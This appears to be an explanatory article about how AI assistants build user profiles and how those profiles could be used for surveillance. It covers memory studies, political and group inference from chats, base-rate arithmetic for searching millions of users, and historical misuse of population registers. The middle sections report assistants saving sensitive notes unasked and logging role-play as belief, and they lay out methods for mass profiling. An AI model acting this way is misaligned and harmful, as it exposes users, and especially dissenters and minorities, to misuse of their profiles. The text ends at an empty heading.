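# Surveillance and misuse of the personal profiles held by AI assistants

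## What an AI assistant records about its user

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google. They run on company servers, so the company receives whatever a user types and usually keeps a copy. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), a statement about a lawsuit. By September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, it put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI also lists what users share (conversations, files, passwords, searches, payment details) and describes it as "among the most sensitive information in your digital life".

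A profile is everything its holder can link to one user. People usually fear two things about such profiles, surveillance and weaponisation. Surveillance is the systematic collection or examination of information about people to watch, sort or influence them. Weaponisation is the use of a record against the person it describes, for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. A bank that scans card payments for fraud practises a kind of surveillance without weaponising the records. A private diary can be weaponised in a divorce even though nobody was watching the diarist. Dissenters are among those with the most to lose from weaponisation. They are people whose views or associations a government or employer wants to discourage or punish, whether or not they have acted on them.

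### A month of use

Ruth, an invented user, is 41 and does payroll for a hospital in Ohio. On the first of the month she opens a free ChatGPT account. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects her name, contact details and date of birth, and her laptop automatically sends its IP address, browser type, device identifiers and the time of each request. The IP address gives a rough location, and her phone will give an exact one if she allows it. Advertisers may also tell OpenAI what she has bought from them, as long as she is on the free plan or the cheap Go plan. In the second week she upgrades to a more expensive plan, and OpenAI adds her payment details and transaction history.

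The conversation log grows faster. It stores what Ruth and the assistant write to each other, with times and account details. On the 3rd, she uploads a test result and asks about palpitations after a change of medication. On the 9th, at one in the morning, she asks whether a hospital can dismiss staff for discussing a union, then what counts as discussing it, then whether two colleagues she names could get into trouble. On the 20th, she pastes in a letter from her sister's immigration lawyer and asks for a plain-English version.

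Meanwhile ChatGPT builds up a memory, a set of notes that an assistant keeps about a user for use in later conversations. Ruth's might record that she works in payroll, takes heart medication, likes short answers and is thinking about a union. Late in the month she connects her Gmail account and tries OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, memory can draw on connected mail and stored files as well as past chats, depending on the user's plan and region. It may also draw on browser data, depending on her settings.

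*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, academics and civil-society groups. One speaker, the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy, warned that assistants linked to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. He added that a government can obtain this material from the company only if the company has kept it, and can tie it to a particular user only if the way it is stored allows this.

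The remaining layer is traits that Ruth never stated. She has typed nothing about how she votes, but anyone holding her log could guess from her questions about unions and immigration. This is called attribute inference. OpenAI says it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, though it does estimate their age and personalise advertisements on the free and Go plans. This layer of Ruth's profile may therefore contain little today, but a later holder of the log could infer more.

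Ruth can see some of this by reading or exporting her old chats and opening a summary of her memory. But OpenAI describes that summary as a high-level view, which may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources it does not display individually. A list of sources under a reply may also leave out factors that shaped it. Even if Ruth turns memory off, OpenAI says in its guidance on temporary chats that it may use earlier conversations for limited safety purposes. OpenAI describes no comparable screen for device records or an age estimate. To see those, Ruth would have to file a request for access, and her right to an answer depends on the state she lives in.

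### What researchers found in ChatGPT's memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of real memories. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers used Prolific, a site where people sign up for studies, to recruit regular ChatGPT users, who requested their own files and donated them. Each participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The analysis covers 80 people, of whom 58 were men. A third were in the United States and most of the others were in Europe. ChatGPT saved its notes by calling an internal tool named "bio", which left a trace in the files, so the researchers could match each note to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes in the files of 65 of the 80 participants.

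ChatGPT created 96 percent of these notes without a request from the user. The researchers calculated this by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", which they found in 84 cases. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the search would miss requests worded differently, and the example terms in the paper are all English, though 30 of the 65 participants wrote mainly in other languages. It is probably not much lower, because Garimella used a language model instead of keywords and arrived at 99.4 percent in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a blog post covering 12,112 notes from 766 users.

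Dash and colleagues gave the GDPR's definitions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it label every note. It marked 28 percent as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing data that the law specially protects, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. Health was the most common type of specially protected data, and 54 percent of participants had at least one note containing data in this class.

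These labels are rough. Two authors labelled 100 English notes by hand and agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, but with the model only 74 percent of the time. Errors matter most for the rarest label, because 7 percent of 2,050 is only about 140 notes and a few dozen mistakes would change that share substantially. The 54 percent figure is even less reliable, because participants with memories had over 30 notes each on average and one wrong label is enough to put a person in the group. Missed diagnoses would have the opposite effect, so it is unclear whether the figure is too high or too low.

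The model also labelled 52 percent of notes as containing psychological content, and agreed with the human labellers 93 percent of the time. But this category covers any mention of a mental state, and 73 percent of the notes in it record a desire, which can be just an ordinary preference or goal. Beliefs, the part that would interest a government looking for dissenters, appear in 11 percent of the psychological notes, or roughly 6 percent of all notes. Beliefs also include a person's self-image and general view of the world, so perhaps only a few of these notes are political.

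Most notes stayed close to what people had typed. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of the last group drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That inference is harmless for a rock band, but if ChatGPT made the same inference from a request for books like a banned manifesto, it would record a political sympathy that the user may not have.

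Garimella found that about 65 percent of the notes in the larger collection held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. But 23 notes contained medical details, some including drug names and doses, and 703 identified real people other than the user, as Ruth's notes might identify her two colleagues. A language model did this labelling too, and Garimella checked only some of it.

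OpenAI stated in its documentation, which Dash and colleagues consulted in January 2026, that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively unless the user asked. Health information nevertheless appeared in the memories of 35 percent of participants. Even allowing generously for labeling errors and the few notes that users did request, the training failed to keep some sensitive information out of memory. OpenAI has since changed the wording and now warns on its help page that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT."

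In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a much-expanded version of a background process that reads across many conversations and keeps a running synthesis, without needing a cue such as "remember". It revises entries over time, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. The older list of separate notes remains available as an option. The percentages above therefore describe a system that OpenAI is replacing, and they may understate what the new one holds. When Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them over all the participants' messages, the share of notes with sensitive content rose from 28 percent to between 32 and 35 percent.

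### How the record differs from older ones

Technology companies held intimate records long before chatbots. Search histories show what worried people and when, email accounts hold private messages, and social networks record who people's friends are. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. Privacy experts consulted for *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*, a 2026 New York Times article published in The Star, judged the risk of sharing data with technology companies to be roughly the same as it always was. Employees, government agencies, lawyers and thieves could reach almost anything on a company's servers, including chats.

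The experts did see something new in how much people now tell assistants. Ruth would have typed four or five words about unions and dismissal into a search engine, but she gave ChatGPT the question, the two follow-ups and the names, which together show what she was considering and what frightened her about it. People also use assistants for therapy and companionship, and so confess things they would never post. Emails can contain reasoning and confessions too, but people usually trim them for the recipient. Before assistants, companies seldom held people's half-formed thoughts at such length. Chat logs do reveal less than older records about Ruth's associates, because the other party is a machine and they appear only when she mentions them.

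Memory adds a further difference. Garimella points out that someone who wanted a quick picture of a person's life would ask for the memory file and skip the long chat history. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues more broadly that the features that make a chatbot useful, such as memory, logging and connected tools, also make the record easy to search and disclose. Christakis notes that the law treats the conversation as an ordinary record, without the protection the same words would have in a consulting room. The experts' view still holds as a claim about who can gain access, but it is less reassuring about what they would find.

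### From collection to use

Several separate events lie between Ruth's question about a union and any harm to her. OpenAI stores the question (collection). A person or a program estimates from it that she favours unions (inference). Somebody reads the log or the estimate (access). Somebody then acts on it, for example by refusing her a promotion (use). Each can happen without the next. A company can store a log for years and infer nothing from it, or make an inference for advertising that no human ever sees, and someone who reads the file can do nothing with it. The order can also vary, since an outsider might obtain the raw log first and draw inferences from it later. Only use against Ruth, for a purpose other than the original one, amounts to weaponisation, so proof that a company collects or reads conversations does not by itself prove weaponisation.

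OpenAI states in its consumer guidance that authorised staff and outside service providers may view conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. On business accounts, the customer's administrators may also see the content.

The last of the four reasons involves people reading many conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it concedes that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin,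 2026) adds that contractors may see a summary of the user's memory above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they live. If Ruth asked about soup, the summary above her question might mention her payroll job, her heart condition and a union.

Other providers do much the same. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic promises that if users let it improve its models with their chats, it will separate the text from their user ID before any review. Google (2026) warns Gemini users that human reviewers, some employed by service providers, look at part of the data. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information.

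Two ChatGPT users have sued over the practice. Their proposed class action alleges that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, September 2026). A second proposed class action alleges that the company took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, October 2026). The plaintiffs have not yet proved either allegation.

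Reviews for abuse work differently, because staff can trace the conversation to an account. Software flags a conversation, and staff then read it and decide what to do about its author. The Star describes a case in which OpenAI's staff investigated a woman in British Columbia after software flagged her messages. They banned her account but did not tell the police, having found no evidence that she was planning anything imminent. Months later, the authorities identified her as the perpetrator of a mass shooting.

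## Inferring political views and group membership from ordinary conversation

Ruth never told ChatGPT how she votes, but political views are linked to much else in a person's life. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that everyday preferences, such as a pickup truck over an electric car or brewed tea over a latte, often correlate with private traits. People befriend others like themselves, end up living near people with similar views, and learn from those around them which tastes and opinions belong together.

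Language models, the programs behind AI assistants, learn these patterns by predicting words across a vast amount of human writing. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they write about and how they phrase it, so a model that predicts their writing well also picks up which words, topics and opinions tend to occur together. It needs no special training to profile people, so anyone with a copy of Ruth's log could paste it into an assistant and ask how the author probably votes.

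### How weak clues add up

Most conversational clues to a person's politics or group membership are weak on their own. Suppose 10 percent of a hospital's staff support a union, and in a given month 30 percent of supporters ask an assistant about overtime rules, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Supporters are then 1.5 times as likely to ask, so seeing the question in an employee's log raises the odds that the employee supports the union from 1:9 to 1.5:9, or from a 10 percent chance to about 14 percent.

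Ten independent clues that each multiply the odds by 1.5 together multiply them by about 57.7. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 6.4:1, or from a probability of 10 percent to 86.5 percent, although any one clue alone would justify no more than a faint suspicion.

Clues are independent only if, among supporters, a person who shows one clue is no more likely than other supporters to show the next, and the same holds among everyone else. Clues from conversation seldom meet this condition. If a new shift rota leads Ruth to ask about overtime, rest breaks and weekend pay, her questions share a cause, and together they reveal little more than one of them would. If ten such questions carry only as much information as four independent ones, the odds reach about 5.1:9, or 36 percent. If they carry only as much as one, the figure stays at 14 percent. A program that multiplied all ten as if they were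 independent would report 86.5 percent in both cases.

If seven of the ten clues suggest support and three equally strong ones count against it, the result is the same as with four supporting clues, again 36 percent. The starting share also matters, especially when someone searches a whole population for a rare group.

### From Facebook Likes to language models

Long before ChatGPT, researchers had shown how revealing such clues could be. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, analysed the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, their statistical model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. The figure was 88 percent for a gay and a straight man, 95 percent for a Black and a white American, and 82 percent for a Christian and a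 Muslim. This is easier than labelling a single stranger, because each pair contains one person from each group.

Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied mostly on indirect clues, such as Likes of Britney Spears and other popular pages, which were only moderately informative. More Likes made the predictions more accurate, but each extra one helped less, probably in part because the information they provide overlaps.

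To train their model, Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people whose traits they already knew. Ten years later, in *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) skipped that step by using nine ready-made language models. They gave the models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and location but nothing political. The best model's first guess was correct 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of what human profilers would cost. In one example, a commuter complains about being stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers labelled the profiles by reading them, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers, who may also be wrong.

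### The Debate.org and Reddit study

Lee and colleagues directly tested whether political views can be inferred from public posts, using two collections. One came from Debate.org, a website where users argued in pairs, one for a proposition and one against. The researchers took the 1,776 users whose profiles gave their party as Republican and the 1,735 whose profiles gave it as Democratic. These users had written 22,265 arguments under 23 headings, such as politics, religion and music.

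Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, has no field for a user's party, so the researchers labelled people by where they commented. They found people who had commented on popular posts in two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and dropped anyone whose comments had a negative average score from other members. They then drew 1,000 people from each forum and labelled them Republican or Democrat. They gathered up to 100 recent comments by each person from across Reddit, excluded the two partisan forums, and combined each person's comments in any one forum into a single text. Removing very short and very long comments left 1,992 people. To check the labels, five human readers guessed the party of sampled users from their comments. Their guesses matched the label 85 percent of the time on average, and the majority guess matched it 92 percent of the time.

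The researchers gave each text to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. Each model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

They graded the answers with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the people flagged who really have the trait, and recall is the share of all the people sought whom the search finds. F1 is a kind of average that stays near the lower of the two, so a program cannot earn a high score by flagging only the few surest cases. A precision of 90 percent with a recall of 30 percent gives an F1 of 0.45, although the ordinary average would be 0.60. Lee and colleagues calculated F1 for each party and took the mean. On this scale random guessing earns about 0.5 and perfect labelling earns 1. GPT-4o scored as follows:

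| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One text, non-political topic | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A user's non-political texts, combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts, combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

A single text was weak evidence. Llama did worse, scoring 0.619 on Debate.org and only 0.534 on Reddit, and older machine-learning methods trained for the task reached at most 0.612 and 0.579. Combining a person's texts improved the results greatly. The researchers tried a simple majority vote, an average weighted by the model's confidence, and a vote among only the texts with the highest-confidence answers, which usually worked best. For non-political texts on Debate.org, the confidence-based methods needed only about 30 percent of what a user had written, so part of the gain came from finding a few revealing texts rather than combining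 many weakly informative ones.

Because the two parties were of equal size, a score of 0.799 means that GPT-4o correctly labelled about four in five Reddit users from their comments in non-political forums. Comments in political forums gave only a slightly higher score. However, GPT-4o had sorted the forums by their descriptions, so an argument about abortion in a health forum would count as non-political. The researchers therefore used other classifiers to remove explicitly political texts and repeated the test. They report that accuracy remained strong.

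After politics itself, the most revealing topics included religion, economics, science, society and health. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from what people wrote about religion, 0.698 from science and 0.687 from health. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed the least. GPT-4o was most confident about texts with words such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Members of both parties used some of the most informative words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally often, so the model must have relied on how people used those words rather than how often.

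It is uncertain how well these results apply to chat logs. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But people post on Reddit and Debate.org to argue with one another, while they mostly use assistants to get something done. Everyone in the sample had also declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, so their views were probably easier to infer than most people's. The sample was half Republican and half Democratic, with no independents or people who ignore politics. If a model were equally accurate when searching for a small minority, it would wrongly flag far more people for each member it found.

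### Tests on real chatbot logs

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used a larger Llama model to infer personal attributes from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. When it got country or gender right, the first 5 percent of a person's history was typically enough.

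The researchers also tested whether the model could infer religion and voting choice for 212 of the Indian participants. It scored 0.71 on religion and 0.52 on the party people had voted for in the 2024 general election. Both scores are less impressive than they look because Zaman and Garimella used a version of F1 that gives more weight to larger groups, so a program can do well by always naming the largest. If 80 percent of the sample were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole, a program that always answered "Hindu" would score 0.71. For the vote, the model chose between the ruling party, the main opposition and any other party. If two-thirds of participants had backed the ruling party, naming it every time would score 0.53. The filter also did not target political opinions, so some users may have stated theirs directly.

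Comparing types of record is more informative because they come from the same people. ChatGPT logs predicted voting best, ahead of Google searches at 0.46, so chats seem to hold more political information than search histories, though perhaps not much in absolute terms. YouTube searches did best for religion, at 0.83, because people look up prayers and rituals by name. The researchers also asked about caste but chose not to test it, since a demonstration might help to legitimise caste profiling.

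The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It treated fluent English or technical skill as a sign that the user was American or British, and failed to identify about half of the Pakistanis as Pakistani. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. People who fit the stereotype of their group are therefore the easiest to expose, while others are more likely to be mislabelled.

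Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained classifiers to sort users into three classes on each of five standard traits. The classifiers beat chance in several cases but not all. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44 percent above the baseline in relative terms, which would raise a baseline of one in three to 48 percent. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy peaked at 61 percent and improved with longer histories. The researchers considered the risk to any one person quite small, but worried about large-scale propaganda tailored to personality.

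Ready-made models may do worse. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three of them on 555 interviews in which people described recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' personality inferences with a questionnaire from the same session, concluded that the models were still limited at this task, and urged caution.

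For health and immigration status, recent evidence comes mainly from simulated users. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 traits taken from real American census records, including race, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Each user held 80 conversations with an assistant. The record eventually revealed more traits when the assistant could consult its memory than when it could not. The assistant kept bringing up earlier details and its own guesses, and the users confirmed them or let them pass. Staab and colleagues had earlier simulated a malicious chatbot that steered people into revealing personal information, but in this study an ordinary helpful assistant had a similar effect.

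Refusing to answer did not protect the simulated users. In some runs, the researchers told them not to state any of their traits, and non-citizens declined to discuss citizenship 19 percentage points more often than citizens did. After a refusal, the next guess leaned towards "not a citizen", so it became right more often for non-citizens and wrong more often for citizens. The same happened with disability and lack of health insurance. Real people may refuse in different patterns. A pilot with eight human participants confirmed that memory exposed more traits, but the sample was too small to establish how often.

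None of these researchers tried to infer sexual orientation from chats, so the evidence that this trait can be inferred still comes from older work such as the study of Facebook Likes.

### Stated, inferred and wrongly attributed views

If Ruth's profile contains the words "supports the union", she may have said so herself, or somebody may have inferred it from her questions about dismissal. Either way, the label can be wrong, because the inference may be bad or she may not have meant what she said. The label alone may not show whether she stated the view or whether she actually holds it.

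Their differences show up when a person asks an assistant to argue for a position they reject. Suppose Ruth supports the union and, to prepare for a staff meeting, asks ChatGPT for the most persuasive speech against the union. She has stated no view, so a careful reader of the log would conclude only that she wanted the speech, and might find her reason in a later message. A program that looked for political language would find a page of anti-union argument, nearly all of it written by the assistant. Zaman and Garimella analysed only what users had typed, which avoids attributing the assistant's words to the user, but a short request for an anti-union speech could still mislead a model.

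Researchers' instructions to a model can cause this error. To count what people disclose, Zaman and Garimella had a model sort messages into types of personal information, and told it that "Whatever the user asks about is about them" unless the user clearly says otherwise. The model classified about one message in 200 as containing a political view. The rule makes sense when someone asks about a rash, but applied to Ruth's log, it could lead a model to record the speech as her opinion and her sister's immigration case as her own.

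*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) reports an experiment with two invented personas, one Republican and one Democratic. The researchers typed each persona's opinions into a separate ChatGPT account, in the first person. When they only repeated the statements, up to ten times, ChatGPT saved nothing to memory. But after an eight-message discussion of abortion, it saved a note that the user "Strongly supports abortion rights", and it then recorded support for diversity programmes and for gun control after one message each. Its later answers to other questions leaned towards each persona's politics, with more about "democracy" and "global" matters for the Democrat and more about the "economy" and "local" matters for the Republican.

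ChatGPT had recorded the researchers' role-play as sincere belief. Any reader would have found the pretense hard to detect, because the researchers wrote as if they meant what they said. They did not test an open request for a speech, which ChatGPT might handle better. But if ChatGPT treated the request as a preference, as it did in the Nirvana case, it would misrepresent Ruth.

Wrong labels can also be hard to correct. In the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, users often left a wrong value unchallenged, and it then entered the record and reappeared in later guesses. To correct it, they had to reveal the true one. Unless Ruth can find and delete a note that she opposes the union, she can correct it only by telling ChatGPT that she supports it. A false label may be as dangerous as a true one. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten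 a person's well-being, freedom or even life.

### How users judge inferences about themselves

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows people what a model can infer from their own ChatGPT histories and which messages led to each inference. In the researchers' illustration, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still finish some work that night. The tool suggests, with 78 percent confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

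Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 such inferences about themselves. On average they felt more curiosity and interest than distress, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, while others were accurate but participants wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Some participants wanted mistakes corrected or removed, and others accepted accurate inferences if they could restrict who else used them. Even participants who described themselves as very concerned about privacy were generally comfortable with the assistant's provider using the inferences, but they were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so.

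These reactions are poor evidence of how people would respond to surveillance. The sample was small, and people who let researchers analyse their chat histories may be more relaxed than most. The researchers also asked about only three uses: improving conversations, advertising, and letting outside apps act on the user's behalf. A participant who is curious to learn that ChatGPT has inferred she supports unions might feel differently if her manager could read that inference. Most users never see such inferences, and Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people struggled to anticipate what a model could infer from a text.

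## Searching millions of users for dissenters or members of a group

A manager who suspects Ruth of supporting the union can read her log, or paste it into an assistant, and judge whether she does. A government that wants to know which of a million users oppose it has no suspect to start from, so someone has to read the logs of many users, nearly all of whom will turn out to be of no interest.

For a long time, the main obstacle to such a search was the time needed to read the logs. Suppose each of the million users has typed 20,000 words. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 80 minutes for one log, so reading them all would take about 700 full-time readers a year. Keyword searches are faster, but a search for "union" returns Ruth's question along with history essays and messages about credit unions and the European Union. A language model can usually tell these apart. At 20 cents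 per million words, an assumed but realistic price for a small model, it could read all 20 billion words for $4,000.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic does not say how many people the unit once had. The office compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong followers, and noted each target's "grab handles", meaning weaknesses that officials could exploit. It used social media and other outside sources, and Anthropic does not mention chatbot logs among them. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate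 spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

### Acts, opinions and membership

Search results are easiest to check when the search is for a specific act. If a ministry wants to know who pasted a leaked memo into an assistant, investigators can compare users' text with the original. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an American case in which federal investigators already knew the wording of a ChatGPT prompt and obtained a warrant to learn who had typed it.

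Opinions are harder to verify. Ruth could support or oppose unions and still ask for an anti-union speech, and there is no original record of her opinion to check. Questioning her may not reveal her view, because frightened people say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Searchers therefore often look for acts they treat as evidence of an opinion, such as sharing a call to a demonstration.

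Membership of a religious or ethnic group usually lasts longer than an opinion, and official records often contain it already. People can also reveal each other's membership. Ruth pasted in a letter from her sister's immigration lawyer, so a search for immigrants could find the sister in Ruth's log even if the sister had never used an assistant. Whoever runs the search also decides who counts as a member. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the company banned a user, probably connected to the Chinese government, who wanted a proposal for a system to give early warning of travel by "Uyghur-related" people considered high-risk, a category the user never defined.

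### The base-rate calculation

The base rate, which is the share of a population that has a trait, largely determines how many of the people a search flags really have the trait. In an example with invented figures, 1 percent of one million users are dissenters, which makes 10,000 dissenters and 990,000 others. A loose classifier finds 80 percent of the dissenters and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. A strict one finds only 30 percent of the dissenters but wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others.

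| | Loose classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenters flagged | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Others flagged | 99,000 | 990 |
| Total flagged | 107,000 | 3,990 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 75% |
| Dissenters missed | 2,000 | 7,000 |

More than nine in ten of the people the loose classifier flags are not dissenters. It flags 80 percent of dissenters and only 10 percent of everyone else, but dissenters are a small fraction of users. A much larger share of the people the strict classifier flags are dissenters, but it misses most dissenters.

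A test on a balanced sample would hide the problem. With 500 dissenters and 500 others, the loose classifier would flag 400 dissenters and 50 others, so 89 percent of its flags would be correct. That share would be much lower in the real population, which has 99 non-dissenters for every dissenter instead of one.

GPT-4o succeeded with about four in five Reddit users in a balanced sample like this one. A classifier that found 80 percent of the dissenters in the example and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others would flag 206,000 people, of whom under 4 percent would be dissenters.

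A searcher could try to improve the results by keeping only the cases the model is most confident about. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored around 0.5, no better than guessing, on the texts it was least confident about, and above 0.8 on those it was most confident about. But the strict classifier in the example is already far more accurate than GPT-4o was on its most confident texts. If half the people in a sample were dissenters, about 300 of every 301 people the classifier flagged would be dissenters.

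A government would also struggle to tell whether a classifier had reached that standard. The Reddit sample contained about 1,000 people from each party, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce only about one mistake. Measuring such a rate would require many thousands of people whose real opinions the government already knew, and a government with a reliable way of learning those opinions would have little need for the classifier. Rarer groups are even harder to identify. If only 0.1 percent of the million users were dissenters, the strict classifier would flag 1,299 people, of whom 23 percent would be dissenters.

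### Why errors may not stop a search

How much 99,000 false flags matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. A police force that can visit 500 people a month would need almost 18 years to visit everyone on the loose list, but only eight months for the strict one. An agency with few officers, or one that must justify each visit to a court, has a practical reason to care about precision and may accept missing 7,000 dissenters to get it.

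An agency that wants a shortlist can tolerate more false positives. The loose search discards 893,000 people and keeps four in five of the dissenters. If a second classifier, equally accurate and with independent errors, then examined the remaining 107,000, it would leave 16,300 people, 39 percent of them dissenters. But a second classifier that used the same logs would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A different kind of record, such as a travel history or a police file, would make a better second check.

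The searcher can also start with a group in which dissenters are more common. If 30 percent of the people who follow an exiled critic on social media are dissenters, even the loose classifier is correct for 77 percent of the followers it flags. Most known operations are more like this than like a search of an entire population. Anthropic reports that in nearly every surveillance case it found, the operators were pursuing communities that their governments had long targeted, including Hong Kong democrats, Tibetans and opponents of the Iranian regime abroad.

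Precision matters even less for intimidation. If officers question 1,000 people from the loose list, about 925 of them will not be dissenters, but they will still tell their families about it. Those who cannot work out why they were questioned may avoid anything that could have been the reason. False accusations can even be deliberate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described how officers might make false accusations against a suspect to an employer or landlord.

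Errors in such a search mostly harm the people wrongly flagged. They may lose a visa or a job without learning that a classifier was involved, and the obvious defence, proving that they do not hold an opinion, is nearly impossible. Some people would also be more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Given the stereotyped errors that Zaman and Garimella found, a search for members of a minority would probably also flag non-members who write like the stereotype.

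### Population registers and censuses

Governments used administrative records to find members of a group long before computers could read text. Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident for everyday purposes, listing their address, family and religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, which about 160,000 people did. Dutch officials could check the registration forms against the municipal cards. They also built a central list and marked the identity cards of Jews with a J. The Germans and their Dutch helpers later deported about 107,000 people, and roughly three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews died.

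Historians can be fairly confident that the records made the deportations easier, because they supplied addresses and made it harder to vanish. They are much less certain how many deaths to attribute to the records. About 40 percent of the Jews in Belgium and about 25 percent of those in France died, but the Netherlands differed from both countries in more than its record-keeping. The SS had more influence over the Dutch occupation government, and Dutch police and officials cooperated extensively. Marnix Croes, in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), showed that survival also varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them kept the same kind of cards. The list of Jews came from the 1941 forms, which people filled in about themselves. The older cards helped officials check that list and keep its addresses current.

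The American case involved counts more than names. The 1940 census recorded race, and federal law promised respondents confidentiality. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, down to the block in some cities. The army used these counts to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast in 1942. The counts did not identify families, and the army reached individuals mainly by posting orders to report.

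In 2007 the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson documented that the bureau had also disclosed names. In 1943 it gave the Treasury Department a list of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. This was legal because Congress had lifted the confidentiality rule the year before. The disclosure is evidence of how quickly a promise of confidentiality can lapse. It is weak evidence about how the army found people on the West Coast, because the list came too late to guide the removals there.

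Officials in both countries could check a column for religion on the Dutch cards or race on the census forms. Chat logs have no such column, but a language model can infer this information for every user, with some errors.

### Monitoring tools in the companies' threat reports

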